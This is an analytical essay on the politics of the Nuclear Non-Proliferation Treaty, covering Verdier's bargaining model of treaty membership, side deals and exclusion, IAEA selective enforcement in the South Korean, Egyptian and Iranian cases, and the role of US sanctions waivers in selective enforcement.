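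Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers carry out their threats and that merely making a threat has some drawback for them. Otherwise they could threaten every country with ruin and never have to act.

### Ten states and three ways to treat them

An invented example shows how a treaty, side deals and exclusion can fit together. It allows rewards but no sanctions or cheating. Ten states have compliance prices of 1 to 10, where a state's compliance price is the least it must be offered to prefer giving up the weapon. Each state that abstains is worth 9 to the great powers, and each treaty or side deal costs 2 to negotiate.

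To extend a treaty from state 3 to state 4, the great powers would have to give up 7 units, because the new member wants 4 and each of the three existing members would get 1 more. A side deal with state 4 would require only 6. A side deal with state 8 would require 10, more than its abstention is worth, so the great powers do better to leave it out.

| Approach | States that join | Total cost | Net gain |
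|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all ten | 1 to 10 | 102 | −12 |
| One treaty at the best single price | 1 to 5 | 27 | 18 |
| Side deals only | 1 to 7 | 42 | 21 |
| Treaty for 1 to 3, side deals for 4 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 41 | 22 |

The treaty in the last row costs 11 and the side deals cost 30. States 3 and 7 are borderline. Securing state 3's abstention costs the same by treaty or by side deal, and securing state 7's costs exactly what it is worth. If agreements cost more to negotiate, the great powers would use the treaty for more states and leave more of the others out.

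Verdier counts Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco among the countries that the treaty's own terms satisfied. South Korea and Egypt needed more. The United States gave Egypt assurances that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on its soil when it became independent, received money, reactor fuel and written assurances about its borders before it joined in 1994. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014. Verdier's model leaves out this danger because he assumes that the great powers keep their promises.

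India, Israel and Pakistan never joined because their price was too high. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and South Africa also stayed out for two decades or more before joining, so exclusion need not be permanent. If Gibbons is right that Cuba joined out of fear, its price fell because *d* had risen.

Side deals also require the great powers to know each state's price, and states have good reason to exaggerate it. Kaplow describes a 1974 memo in which Japanese defence officials argued that if Japan could build the bomb, Washington would offer it a stronger guarantee. Thompson and Verdier think founders who cannot tell real prices from inflated ones should give up side deals and make everyone the same offer. In the example, all seven states would ask for 7 and cost 9 each, which would wipe out the gain. The great powers would do better with the single treaty in the second row, which earns 18 but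 loses states 6 and 7.

### Who ratified, and when

Verdier tested his argument on whether and when 157 countries ratified the NPT, up to 2002. His statistical method estimates how much each factor changes the rate at which countries still outside the treaty join it.

| Factor | Change in the ratification rate |
|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry with another country | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
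| Higher income per head (one standard deviation) | −35% |
| Larger population (one standard deviation) | −23% |
| More American aid per head (one standard deviation) | +4% |
| Years of the supplier split, 1977–91 | −50% |

An enduring rivalry here means at least six military disputes over twenty years. If 10 per cent of countries without such a rivalry joined in a given year, about 6 per cent of otherwise similar countries with one would join. Income and population stand in for *c*, since large, rich countries can more easily afford a bomb.

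The pattern fits the model, but the result for guarantees depends on how Verdier handled Latin America. In his first estimate, neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect. Both became significant once he separated out the members of the Rio Pact, a 1947 defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. These members joined the NPT at a rate 57 per cent lower than other countries. He offers no firm explanation, but Latin American governments may have had less need of the NPT because they had negotiated their own treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967.

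A US security guarantee is also a sign of closeness to the United States, so Gibbons's theory would predict much the same result. Ratifying the treaty is also different from complying with it, a distinction Solingen (1995) draws in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation* by remarking that "Iraq is no Costa Rica". Both countries had ratified, but Iraq then tried to build a bomb, and Verdier's test counts the two as equal successes.

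The figure for the supplier split is the hardest to interpret. An earlier version of Verdier's test used a marker for the years after 1991, when the ratification rate more than doubled. He replaced it with one for 1977–91, arguing that the suppliers' cartel revived at about the time the Cold War ended. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the suppliers' reunion from that of the Soviet collapse, which also created new countries that the great powers were eager to sign up.

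### A conjecture that contradicts its own formula

Verdier's article gives two opposite versions of one of the predictions he derived from the model, about the cost of punishing outsiders. In the text, he explains that the regime becomes more inclusive when it is more expensive to punish countries that stay out. In the formal statement just below, Conjecture 3, he states that a higher sanctioning cost increases the risk of exclusion.

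The appendix settles the matter. Let *V* be the value of one state's abstention, *T* the cost of negotiating a deal, ρ the cost of carrying out each unit of sanction on an outsider, and σ the cost of threatening cheats with each unit of sanction. In the case Verdier analyses, where the great powers use both rewards and sanctions, they are indifferent about including a country whose rivalry equals

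*y* = *c* + (*V* − *T* + ρ*d*) / (1 + σ*q*/(1 − *q*)).

They exclude countries with a rivalry above *y*. A rise in ρ raises *y*, so fewer countries stay out. The conjecture as printed is therefore backwards, though the explanation in the text is right.

Suppose the great powers would have to pay a country 2 more to join than its abstention from nuclear weapons is worth to them. If punishing it for staying out costs 1, they will leave it out and punish it. If punishment costs 3, they will pay it to join, because that costs them less.

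This assumes they always punish a country they leave out. Between 1977 and 1991 the suppliers largely stopped doing so, which in the model lowers *d* rather than raising ρ. With a smaller *d*, countries want a larger reward, and the great powers did not offer one. Weak inspection also suggests a high *q*: after Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme with 7,000 employees that inspectors missed for nearly a decade. A lower *d* and a higher *q* both reduce *y*. The slump in ratifications therefore fits the model, but not the conjecture Verdier used it to support.

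Governments that find punishment too expensive often choose a response that Verdier leaves out. They neither pay the country's price nor punish it.

### Exclusion and exemption

Exclusion means leaving a state outside the rules, with or without punishment, because securing its compliance would take too much. Exemption means letting a state receive benefits or escape penalties without meeting the condition imposed on others. For example, an exempted state can buy foreign reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons, whereas an excluded state has to go without the reactors.

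Verdier's model allows only for exclusion, and every excluded state in it suffers *d*. But he notes that Jimmy Carter's administration exempted India from sanctions and that Ronald Reagan's continued military aid to Pakistan. His article appeared online in July 2008, two months before the NSG exempted India from its main condition of sale.

A country can be excluded under one rule and exempt from another, so neither label alone fully describes its treatment. In the 1980s, Pakistan struggled to buy nuclear equipment openly but escaped American sanctions. Israel still cannot meet the suppliers' condition of full-scope safeguards, but it buys advanced American aircraft.

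The two also give other countries different incentives. A member that sees an outsider punished learns that refusal brings the sanction *d*, so the reward it needs to stay in the treaty doesn't change. A member that sees an outsider excused may wonder whether it would be excused too. Take a country with *z* = 6, *c* = 1 and *d* = 3, which will stay for a reward of 2. If it comes to believe it has a one-in-three chance of escaping the sanction, the sanction it expects falls to 2 and the reward it needs rises to 3, so it would do better to leave than to stay for the old reward.

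The effect of an exemption on another member depends largely on whether that member thinks it resembles the exempted country. A government with nothing to offer a great power will think it has almost no chance of an exemption, so the terms it demands will hardly change.

### Do the great powers act as one?

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer. He assumes that repeated dealings over many years keep them united, but he does not model their bargaining with one another.

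The assumption leaves out the problem of who pays. In the ten-state example, suppose that 5 of the 9 in value goes to the United States and 4 to the Soviet Union. Bringing in state 6 costs 8, so the superpowers would together gain 1, but neither would pay the 8 alone. Acting alone, the United States would bring in no more than three of the ten states, and the Soviet Union would benefit without paying anything.

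A second great power can also weaken the first one's threats. If Washington imposes a sanction that would cause a country to lose 3 units, and Moscow makes up 2 of them through trade, the country loses only 1, and the inducement needed to win its compliance rises by 2. Competition between suppliers has the same effect.

The assumption was reasonable for a few years around 1968, because the superpowers were colluding. Verdier's own evidence suggests that it fits the next two decades less well, since ratifications fell off when the suppliers stopped acting together. It fits the present badly. In 2022 Russia blocked the NPT review conference's final document over references to the war in Ukraine and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Russia and China have also shielded North Korea and Iran in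 the Security Council. The great powers may still agree that a particular country should not have the bomb, but a country that would need large concessions to forgo it can now look for a patron to help it withstand the penalty.

### Does exclusion stay local?

Verdier assumes that each country has exactly one rival. Brazil, he points out, cared much more about an Argentine bomb than about a North Korean or Iranian one. Under this assumption, leaving India out of the treaty cannot make it harder to get any country except Pakistan to join. He concedes that some arms races involve more than two countries, since Chile worried about both Brazil and Argentina.

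Verdier's payoffs even imply that a rival's bomb doesn't change the reward a country requires to forgo nuclear weapons, because arming improves its position by *z* − *c* whether or not the rival arms. That is hard to believe. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and Kaplow notes that most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to give it up too. Verdier himself found that countries were more likely to ratify once their neighbours had, although the statistical evidence was weak.

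The pairing is also a problem. Both countries in a pair have the same *z*, so the great powers should bring in both or neither. India and Pakistan fit this, but Egypt joined in 1981 while Israel stayed out.

The evidence is divided on whether exclusion affects countries outside the rivalry. Verdier found that the total number of ratifications had no noticeable effect on whether another country joined. He also cites the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, who found no link between total ratifications and decisions to start weapons programmes. Both results suggest that governments pay little attention to distant countries.

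Kaplow's results point the other way. He studied NPT members from 1968 to 2010 and counted how many were seeking the bomb each year. When that number had risen over the previous three years, a member was more likely to be seeking the bomb itself. The effect appeared only when at least a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. Kaplow argues that without good inspections, a government can learn very little from a record with few violations, because cheats may have escaped notice. A rival country's nuclear programme had no statistically significant effect in his models, although it ought to matter most if arms races are local.

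His evidence is weaker than it looks. Only nine countries belonged to the treaty during all or part of a weapons programme. His count of violators also appears to include the country whose behaviour it is meant to explain, which would automatically produce some of the correlation. Most importantly, he counted only members that cheated, which leaves out India, Israel and Pakistan because they never joined. A government alarmed by cheating among other members may be unconcerned about a weapons programme in a country that never promised to forgo one.

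Regional disputes certainly affect countries that have no part in them. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states have long sought in response to Israel's arsenal. But losing a conference document does little harm, and it does not show that any government began demanding more in return for staying non-nuclear.

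Verdier disagrees with scholars who think India's exclusion could rally developing countries against the treaty. In his view, India demanded unusually much in return for joining, and only a handful of other countries were in a similar position. India wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. He argues that meeting this demand would have weakened the arsenals behind American and Soviet guarantees, so that protected countries would have reconsidered their own membership. This is a reasonable defence of leaving India out, but in making it he also concedes that meeting one country's terms can change what another requires for its membership.

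Even a modest effect of this kind would change the best policy. If each of the ten states left out raised the price of all the others by 0.5, the great powers would first leave out states 8, 9 and 10, as before. The prices of states 6 and 7 would then exceed their value, so the great powers would drop them, and that would raise the price of state 5 above its value as well. Six of the ten would end up outside, for a net gain of 7. Great powers that anticipated this would bring in all ten from the start, with a treaty for the three with the lowest prices and side deals for the rest, and gain 16. If each exclusion raised other prices by only 0.1, they would still do best to leave out states 8, 9 and 10. No one has measured the size of this effect for the countries outside the NPT.

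## Selective enforcement and how to recognise it

Whether an exception for Pakistan tempts other governments depends partly on why Pakistan escaped enforcement. If one state is spared because its breach was trivial or already over, another state with a large and active programme has no reason to expect the same treatment. Anyone alleging selective enforcement therefore has to show that the cases were comparable.

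### Five ways to spare a state

- Not looking: the enforcer leaves a suspicious site alone. The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" of a place that a state has not declared, but before 1991 it had never used this power on a suspect site.
- Not telling: the enforcer learns of a breach and keeps quiet, as Washington did about Iraq in the 1980s.
- Not finding a breach: the facts are known, but the responsible body declines to call them non-compliance, as the IAEA's Board did with South Korea in 2004.
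- Not punishing: the breach is acknowledged, but someone blocks the penalty, as Russia and China did for North Korea in 2022.
- Granting a waiver: the enforcer admits that a rule applies and formally sets it aside, as American presidents did for Pakistan.

Outsiders can count vetoes and waivers but not inspections that nobody requested. Coe and Vaynman's data on superpower pressure, for example, can capture a missing penalty much more easily than a missing inspection. A count of favours based on public sources will therefore be too low, probably by the most for states whose protectors prevent questions from being asked at all.

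### What a fair comparison holds constant

Unequal outcomes do not prove that the IAEA's Board favoured one state over another. A fair comparison also considers whether both states were bound by the same rule, how close each breach came to producing a weapon, how long it lasted, whether the government lied about it, who revealed it, and whether the state then cooperated. The inspectors' evidence should be about equally good in both cases.

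An impartial enforcer might also reasonably spare one state and punish another because the penalties would have different effects. Sanctions achieve little against a state that has already dismantled its equipment, and they may fail against a state that will not give way however severe they are. Punishment can harm the enforcer too, for instance by ending its use of a military base.

But friendship affects some of these factors. Punishing an ally hurts the enforcer partly because the two are allies, so an analyst who compares only cases where punishment would hurt the enforcer equally will miss some of the favouritism. Comparing only cases with equal cooperation creates a similar problem, because a government that trusts the enforcer can confess with less fear.

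Favouritism is easier to recognise if the finding is separated from the penalty. The consequences of sanctions can reasonably justify a lighter penalty, but they have no bearing on whether a state broke its agreement. Softening a finding to avoid awkward consequences is therefore better evidence of favouritism than a light penalty.

### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

Between 2003 and 2006 the IAEA dealt with three states that had accepted comprehensive safeguards but failed to declare some of their nuclear work. It reported Iran to the Security Council but not South Korea or Egypt, both friendly to the United States.

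The South Korean figures below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). Most of the Egyptian figures come from *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009), which Goldschmidt wrote after leaving his post as the agency's head of safeguards.

| | South Korea | Egypt | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | 200 mg of enriched uranium, a plutonium experiment, 154 kg of uranium metal | 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal, small experiments with irradiated material | Enrichment by centrifuge and laser, a plutonium experiment, uranium imports and conversion |
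| Duration | 1982 to 2000, with an earlier chemical experiment | Irradiation experiments from about 1990 to 2003 | Up to 18 years |
| Concealment | False reports, denials, two refused visits | No proof that it was deliberate | Denials, delayed access, changing accounts |
| Cooperation | Active from August 2004 | Handed over undeclared material, refused the Additional Protocol | Fuller from late 2003, reduced from 2006 |
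| Board's response | "Serious concern", no finding of non-compliance | No finding of non-compliance | Found non-compliant in 2005, reported to the Council in 2006 |

Egypt's treatment is the easiest to explain without appealing to friendship. The Arms Control Association reported that the country had no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and the inquiry began with documents that current and former staff of its atomic energy authority had published. IAEA diplomats thought Egypt's breaches were minor compared with those of Iran and South Korea, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*.

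Goldschmidt agrees that nothing known about Egypt pointed to deliberate concealment. He objects to the IAEA's own silence, and if the agency favoured Egypt, it did so by not reporting what it knew sooner. After a report in February 2005, Egypt produced more undeclared material, and in 2007 and 2008 samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium from an unknown source. The agency's staff told the Board about this only in their annual report for 2008. They also concluded that Egypt's declared material remained in peaceful use, which Goldschmidt calls "correct but misleading" because the problem was the undeclared material.

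South Korea is a harder case. The quantities were tiny. The fuel in the South Korean experiment contained about 0.7 g of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the roughly 8 kg that the IAEA estimates a first bomb might require. But some of the uranium reached 77 per cent enrichment, although the average was about 10 per cent.

The government had also misled inspectors for years. In 1983 it reported the fuel assembly from the plutonium experiment as discarded and unirradiated, although its scientists had irradiated and dissolved it. Inspectors found traces of plutonium in 1997, and South Korea did not admit the experiment until March 2004. It refused inspectors access to its laser laboratory in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and insisted until August 2004 that the laser work involved no nuclear material. It then said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

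Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) claims that South Korea admitted to every kind of breach that Iran had committed up to 2003. There are real similarities. For example, both countries used natural uranium in laser enrichment experiments, 3.5 kg in South Korea and 8 kg in Iran. But the article counts at least ten South Korean enrichment experiments, while the IAEA's count of ten includes tests that only evaporated uranium or measured its spectrum, and the enrichment itself took place in 2000.

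The larger omission is Iran's centrifuge programme. Iran had bought designs and parts through the Khan network, secretly tested centrifuges with uranium, and begun building a plant at Natanz for tens of thousands of them. South Korea had nothing comparable. NTI's *Iran and the IAEA* notes that the agency's November 2003 report listed at least nine cases of undeclared foreign help to Iran, though the agency found no conclusive evidence of a weapons programme. These differences justify heavier pressure on Iran.

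South Korea's corrective actions alone do not explain why the IAEA Board avoided finding it non-compliant. On 26 November 2004, the Board's chairman concluded that South Korea had failed to report its activities as its safeguards agreement required. The chairman called this a serious concern, but noted the small quantities involved and welcomed the country's corrective actions. Eight months earlier, the Board had found Libya non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its decision to give up its weapons programme. Libya's breaches were much graver, but the case shows that the Board could find a cooperative state non-compliant without seeking to punish it.

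There are impartial reasons for the Board's restraint. Under Carlson's requirement of a material breach, members could argue that gram quantities were too small to qualify. The Arms Control Association also reported that South Korea disclosed the laser work after ratifying the Additional Protocol. A harsh response might have discouraged other governments from accepting the protocol and disclosing undeclared work of their own.

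Iran received lenient treatment at first too. The Board knew of Iran's main breaches by November 2003 but, as Langenbach points out, did not call them non-compliance until September 2005. The 2005 IAEA resolution cited failures detailed in the November 2003 report. In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend its enrichment work, and they held back a referral while the suspension lasted. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. The suspension had been voluntary, so resuming under inspection did not in itself break the safeguards agreement, but the finding of non-compliance followed within weeks.

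The vote was 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). South Korea voted in favour, ten months after its own case. Dawn's *IAEA refers Iran to Security Council* reported that Russia and China opposed a referral at the time. But both voted for one in February 2006, after Iran had restarted enrichment work. These votes make it hard to attribute the referral to American hostility alone.

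Friendship therefore explains very little of Egypt's treatment, and little of South Korea's escape from sanctions. It probably explains more of why the Board did not find South Korea in noncompliance. A hostile government that had filed false reports, refused visits and enriched uranium would have had trouble persuading the Board to settle for an expression of concern.

### A reason to hide a breach

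An enforcer sometimes has a reason other than friendship to stay silent about a violation. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that exposing violations can do harm in two ways, contrary to the common view that exposure strengthens rules.

News of a violation can lead other governments to break the rule too, either because they become pessimistic about compliance or because they feel threatened. Governments may follow a rule partly because they believe that nearly everyone else does, and that breaking it would damage their reputation. News of a violation raises the known rate of non-compliance and makes breaking the rule seem less shameful. Sociologists and economists have found similar effects among taxpayers and members of youth gangs. A government that learns of a neighbour's weapons programme may also feel threatened and decide it needs its own.

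The two political scientists built a game with three states: an enforcer, a possible violator, and a third state that stands for the rest of the world.

1. Chance determines whether the violator would gain a lot or a little from a bomb, and the violator decides whether to start a programme.
2. The enforcer sees the programme, but the third state does not. Chance also determines whether the enforcer can impose a heavy punishment or only a light one.
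3. The enforcer exposes the programme or hides it. Hiding has a small cost.
4. If exposed, the violator gives up and is forgiven, or continues and takes the punishment.
5. The third state decides whether to arm.

The enforcer has a reason to hide a programme only if the third state would arm in response to it and the violator would not back down under pressure. If pressure would make the violator give up the programme, exposure solves the problem and reassures everyone. If the third state would arm whatever the violator did, or would never arm, hiding the programme would achieve nothing, so the enforcer exposes it.

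In symbols, let *b* be what the third state gains directly from a bomb, *d* the extra security it gets from matching an armed violator, and Ω the value it places on having one state, itself or the other, follow the rules. The third state will arm only in response to a known violation when

*b* < Ω < *b* + *d*.

Hiding would also fail if the third state knew how much the violator wanted a bomb and how much leverage the enforcer had, because that state could then work out what the silence meant.

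In an invented example, the third state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the violator starts a programme. The enforcer can stop half of such programmes. It exposes those and hides the rest. The third state then hears nothing in 70 cases out of 100, and in 30 of those 70 the violator gets a bomb, a chance of 43 per cent. If arming needlessly would be as bad for the third state as facing a bomb unarmed, it will arm only when this chance is above half, so it stays non-nuclear. A monitor that had to publish everything would reveal those 30 bombs, and the third state would arm each time.

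But if the third state comes to believe that the enforcer can stop only one programme in five, the chance it assigns to a hidden bomb rises to 55 per cent, and it arms even though nobody has exposed anything.

Carnegie and Carson warn that concealment may prevent proliferation in the short term but weaken confidence in the regime later. If the game is repeated, other governments gradually learn from independent sources that the enforcer has been hiding violations. They then stop trusting its silence, more of them arm, and the enforcer can no longer rely on concealment. Carnegie and Carson suggest that American secrecy may have been one reason why the IAEA gained stronger powers after 1990. They also suggest that an international monitor with less discretion could reduce the problem, though Goldschmidt's account of Egypt shows that the IAEA's staff have some discretion too.

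### What the declassified files show

Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on American responses to secret nuclear programmes. They used declassified documents to establish whether officials at the time thought a state would give in, and whether they expected other countries to react by seeking weapons.

| What American officials expected | Cases | American response |
|---|---|---|
| The state would not give in, and others might react | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Hid what it knew |
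| The state would not give in, but others were unlikely to react | Argentina, Brazil | Publicised |
| The state would probably give in | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria, Iraq after 1990 | Publicised |

Israel is their clearest case. Henry Kissinger told Richard Nixon in 1969 that the United States might be unable to control Israel's nuclear programme but could persuade Israel to keep it secret. He thought "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection, and that countries further away would be less willing to sign the NPT.

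American officials could not hide India's 1974 nuclear explosion, but they could play down what they thought it meant. They privately believed that India would go on to make weapons, yet the State Department told its embassy to answer questions in a "low-key" tone. In the second half of the 1980s, American intelligence detected that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and officials did not mention it in public. They doubted that pressure would work, and thought an Iraqi bomb might tempt Syria and Iran to seek their own.

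Brazil and Argentina are useful comparisons because Washington did not expect to stop them either. But officials saw the two countries as mild rivals, and few others seemed likely to react, so there was less reason for secrecy.

The pattern fits the theory well, but partly because of how Carnegie and Carson code the cases. They count private warnings to other governments and authorised leaks to newspapers as publicity. By that standard the United States publicised South Korea's programme in the 1970s, even though it relied on quiet talks with suppliers and anonymous briefings and avoided the open accusations it would have made against an enemy. They also describe the danger from South Africa as severe because its programme began when the treaty was young, yet by their own account the United States turned to concealment mainly in the 1980s, when the treaty was no longer new.

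They argue against the rival explanation that Washington simply hid its allies' violations, since India and Iraq were not allies, and South Korea and Taiwan were exposed despite being close to the United States. This is a good answer, but it is weaker against the theory that Washington hid violations by states it found useful. The United States wanted to trade with Iraq and draw it closer, and it valued Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as Cold War partners. Of the five hidden cases, only India is hard to describe as useful to Washington at the time.

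Pakistan ought to help separate the two explanations. Carnegie and Carson say that Washington's decision to conceal Pakistan's nuclear programme came before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which made Pakistan vital. But they also say in a note that Washington did not try to hide the programme before 1980 and had given France intelligence about it. Both statements can be true only if officials planned the concealment before the invasion but began it only afterwards, when Pakistan had become useful. They concede that their mechanisms were not the only reason Washington acted as it did. Another was that an honest public statement about the programme would have triggered sanctions under American law.

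### Sanctions laws and their exits

Congress passed three main provisions that linked American aid to nuclear restraint, each named after the senator who sponsored it.

| Provision | What stopped aid | How a president could keep it flowing |
|---|---|---|
| Symington, 1976 | Trade in enrichment technology without full safeguards | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests, and that the country had given reliable assurances against building weapons |
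| Glenn, 1977 | Trade in reprocessing technology, or a nuclear explosion by a state outside the recognised five | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger common defence and security |
| Pressler, 1985 | For Pakistan only, the lack of a yearly certificate | Certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one |

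The Symington and Glenn rules on technology had selective effects despite their general wording. They came to apply only to transfers made on or after 4 August 1977, so they did not cover the French help that Israel had used to build its plutonium plant. The waivers added a second kind of selectivity, because a president was most likely to find a vital interest at stake when the United States needed the country concerned.

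Jimmy Carter's administration cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington provision in April 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Ronald Reagan wanted to resume aid on a much larger scale, but Pakistan was still enriching uranium, and he could hardly claim to have reliable assurances. In 1981 Congress gave him a waiver for Pakistan, valid until 1987, that required only a finding of national interest. An aid package of $3.2 billion over six years followed.

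The Pressler provision looked stricter because it made aid depend on a statement of fact. It was also a compromise that allowed aid to continue, whereas a tougher proposal would have required the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a bomb. American officials concluded in 1986 that Pakistan could produce a weapon, according to Carnegie and Carson, but Reagan continued to certify that it did not possess one. His administration took "possess" to mean an assembled device, so a country could have all the parts of a bomb and still qualify for aid.

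Strict laws can move leniency from the penalty to the earlier decision about whether a country broke the rule. If a president must impose a penalty once he admits a breach, he has a reason to avoid admitting it, to define it narrowly, or to discourage officials from looking too closely. The power to waive the penalty lets him admit the breach without punishing it. Miller credits these laws with deterring dependent countries, but their effect on official candour was worse.

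George H. W. Bush certified in 1989 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, but he refused to certify it again in October 1990, and most aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by then, so Washington needed Pakistan less. American intelligence had also concluded by 1990 that Pakistan had machined uranium into bomb cores, which made another certificate hard to justify even on a narrow reading of "possess". Either change could have ended the certificates, and we can't tell from the timing alone which one did.

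In 1994 Congress tried to remove this discretion for nuclear tests by making the Glenn sanctions nearly automatic. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions on both. But Pakistan bought a lot of American wheat, and farm-state legislators did not want to lose the sales. In July Congress exempted food exports, and in October it allowed the president to waive many of the remaining sanctions for a year. Congress made these first exceptions more to protect American farmers and exporters than out of friendship towards either country.

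## The argument that exceptions are stable

Congress's quick retreat from the 1998 sanctions may help explain why the nonproliferation order has lasted, since a rule that can be relaxed under pressure can survive cases that a stricter rule would not. A critic could also call the retreat a failure of resolve.

The argument for stability has four premises. Very few states can obtain an exception. The other members of the NPT stay non-nuclear for their own security, and would not arm just because a great power had excused a distant country. States that receive an exception accept limits on what they do with it. Finally, a rule that allows exceptions in hard cases lasts longer than one that forces a great power to either punish a vital partner or openly abandon the rule.

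### Few states qualify

To build a bomb and escape punishment, a state needs a strong motive, the ability to make the weapon, and a great power willing to protect it. Suppose one state in five had each of these, and having one did not make the others more likely. Then only one state in 125 would have all three, or one or two of the world's roughly 190 states.

The historical record roughly fits this argument. Kaplow counts 16 states outside the recognised five that have had an active weapons programme since 1968. No great power shielded Iraq, Libya or Syria for long. The United States protected South Korea and Taiwan but used its influence to stop their programmes. Only Israel, India and Pakistan have kept their weapons and won lasting acceptance from Washington. Verdier likewise thought that few countries would demand as much as India did.

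But more states could come to qualify. A country on a dangerous frontier often has reason to want the bomb and is valuable to a great power, so motive and protection tend to go together. Civilian nuclear technology has spread too. Kaplow lists Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia among the countries that have or are seeking nuclear plants they could convert to weapons work. If half of all states could build a bomb, the calculation above would give nearly four qualifying states. The number of possible protectors has also grown, and Russia now shields North Korea.

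Exceptions are also more common if one counts smaller favours. Saudi Arabia joined the NPT but put off its required safeguards agreement for 20 years, and Kaplow notes that the United States tolerated the delay.

### Why other members would stay non-nuclear

Most governments have no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would help. In Kaplow's statistical analysis, recent cheating by other members makes little difference to a typical member, which was unlikely to seek the bomb anyway. Zambia, for example, seems very unlikely to start a weapons programme because the United States waived sanctions on Pakistan.

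Japan is a better test because it could build a bomb if it chose to. Kaplow reports that in the treaty's early years, Japanese officials warned American representatives that further nuclear tests by India or others, or a Chinese build-up, could lead Japan to seek its own deterrent. China expanded its arsenal and India tested again in 1998, but Japan stayed non-nuclear. It had an American security guarantee, and its officials may have exaggerated the danger to get a firmer one.

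Japan's reasons for forgoing nuclear weapons also point to a weakness in the premise. A Japanese defence study of 1994–95 concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve the country's goals, and listed the harm from a breakdown of the nonproliferation regime among the disadvantages. A government that abstains partly to protect the regime has less reason to abstain once others have damaged it.

The few members that might build a bomb seem to pay attention to how others behave. Kaplow found that when the treaty's compliance record went from slightly improving to slightly worsening, these members' probability of seeking the bomb was about 25 percentage points higher. The link between the treaty's record and the pursuit of weapons remained when he counted only violations outside a country's own region, which suggests that distant cases matter. But his count leaves out the three holdout states,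 so it is only indirect evidence about exceptions.

### What excused states give in return

The bargains that Rabinowitz and Miller documented kept several programmes quiet for years, and India has not tested since 1998. These limits were weakest on exports. The Khan network, which sold enrichment technology, grew out of the Pakistani programme that Washington tolerated. Nobody has shown that any government sought the bomb because Washington had excused Pakistan. The exception did more harm through trade than by example, so a search for governments that imitated Pakistan would miss most of that harm.

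Restraint on testing also depends partly on the five recognised powers. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the United States has threatened to resume nuclear tests and has accused Russia and China of conducting them. If one of the five tested openly, India would find it easier to do the same.

### Rules that bend

The idea that a rule can survive frequent violation has a longer history in the study of international relations. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined the principle that outsiders should not interfere in how a state governs itself. Strong states have professed this principle for centuries and broken it when they had the power and a good enough reason. After the First World War, for example, the victors made Poland and other new states sign treaties protecting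 minorities, but did not accept the same duties themselves.

Krasner calls this "organized hypocrisy", meaning that a norm lasts a long time even though states often violate it. Rulers have to satisfy different audiences, and they can benefit from professing a principle to one and breaking it for another. No higher authority can force them to do what they say.

In the 1980s, the United States was sending Pakistan billions of dollars in aid while urging other countries to renounce nuclear weapons, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to reach consensus at the NPT's 1985 review conference. Chatham House cites this cooperation as an example of what rivals can do in a tense period.

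But the comparison with sovereignty is inexact, because a government wants to be free from interference no matter how often stronger states interfere elsewhere. Giving up the bomb is a burden for a government that would like one, and it may become less willing to bear that burden if others escape it.

Human rights treaties are another possible model. *Durable institution under fire?* cites research by Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggesting that flexibility can strengthen such treaties. Many of them let a government suspend some duties during an emergency, so it need not choose between breaking the treaty and leaving it. But Kaplow, citing the political scientist Beth Simmons, points out that these treaties hardly depend on reciprocity, since a government that mistreats its citizens gives its neighbour little reason to do the same. Flexibility is riskier in a nonproliferation treaty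 because a government that builds a nuclear weapon may well give its neighbour a reason to build one too.

Martha Finnemore's *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2008) is the most direct treatment of how much hypocrisy a leading state can sustain. Finnemore argues that a unipole, the only great power of its time, often fails to get its way because it needs other states to accept its power as legitimate. It usually seeks that legitimacy by working through institutions and rules. The rules then develop in ways it does not fully control, and eventually they conflict with something it wants.

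The unipole can then follow the rule against its own interests, give up the rule, or profess it while breaking it. Finnemore thinks that "judicious" hypocrisy can reconcile a state's ideals with its interests, and that even a principle that is mostly broken can have lasting effects. But "unrestrained" hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy of the unipole's power. The limit on hypocrisy therefore depends on how other states react. Finnemore does not set it at a particular number of exceptions, and a great power may discover it only after crossing it.

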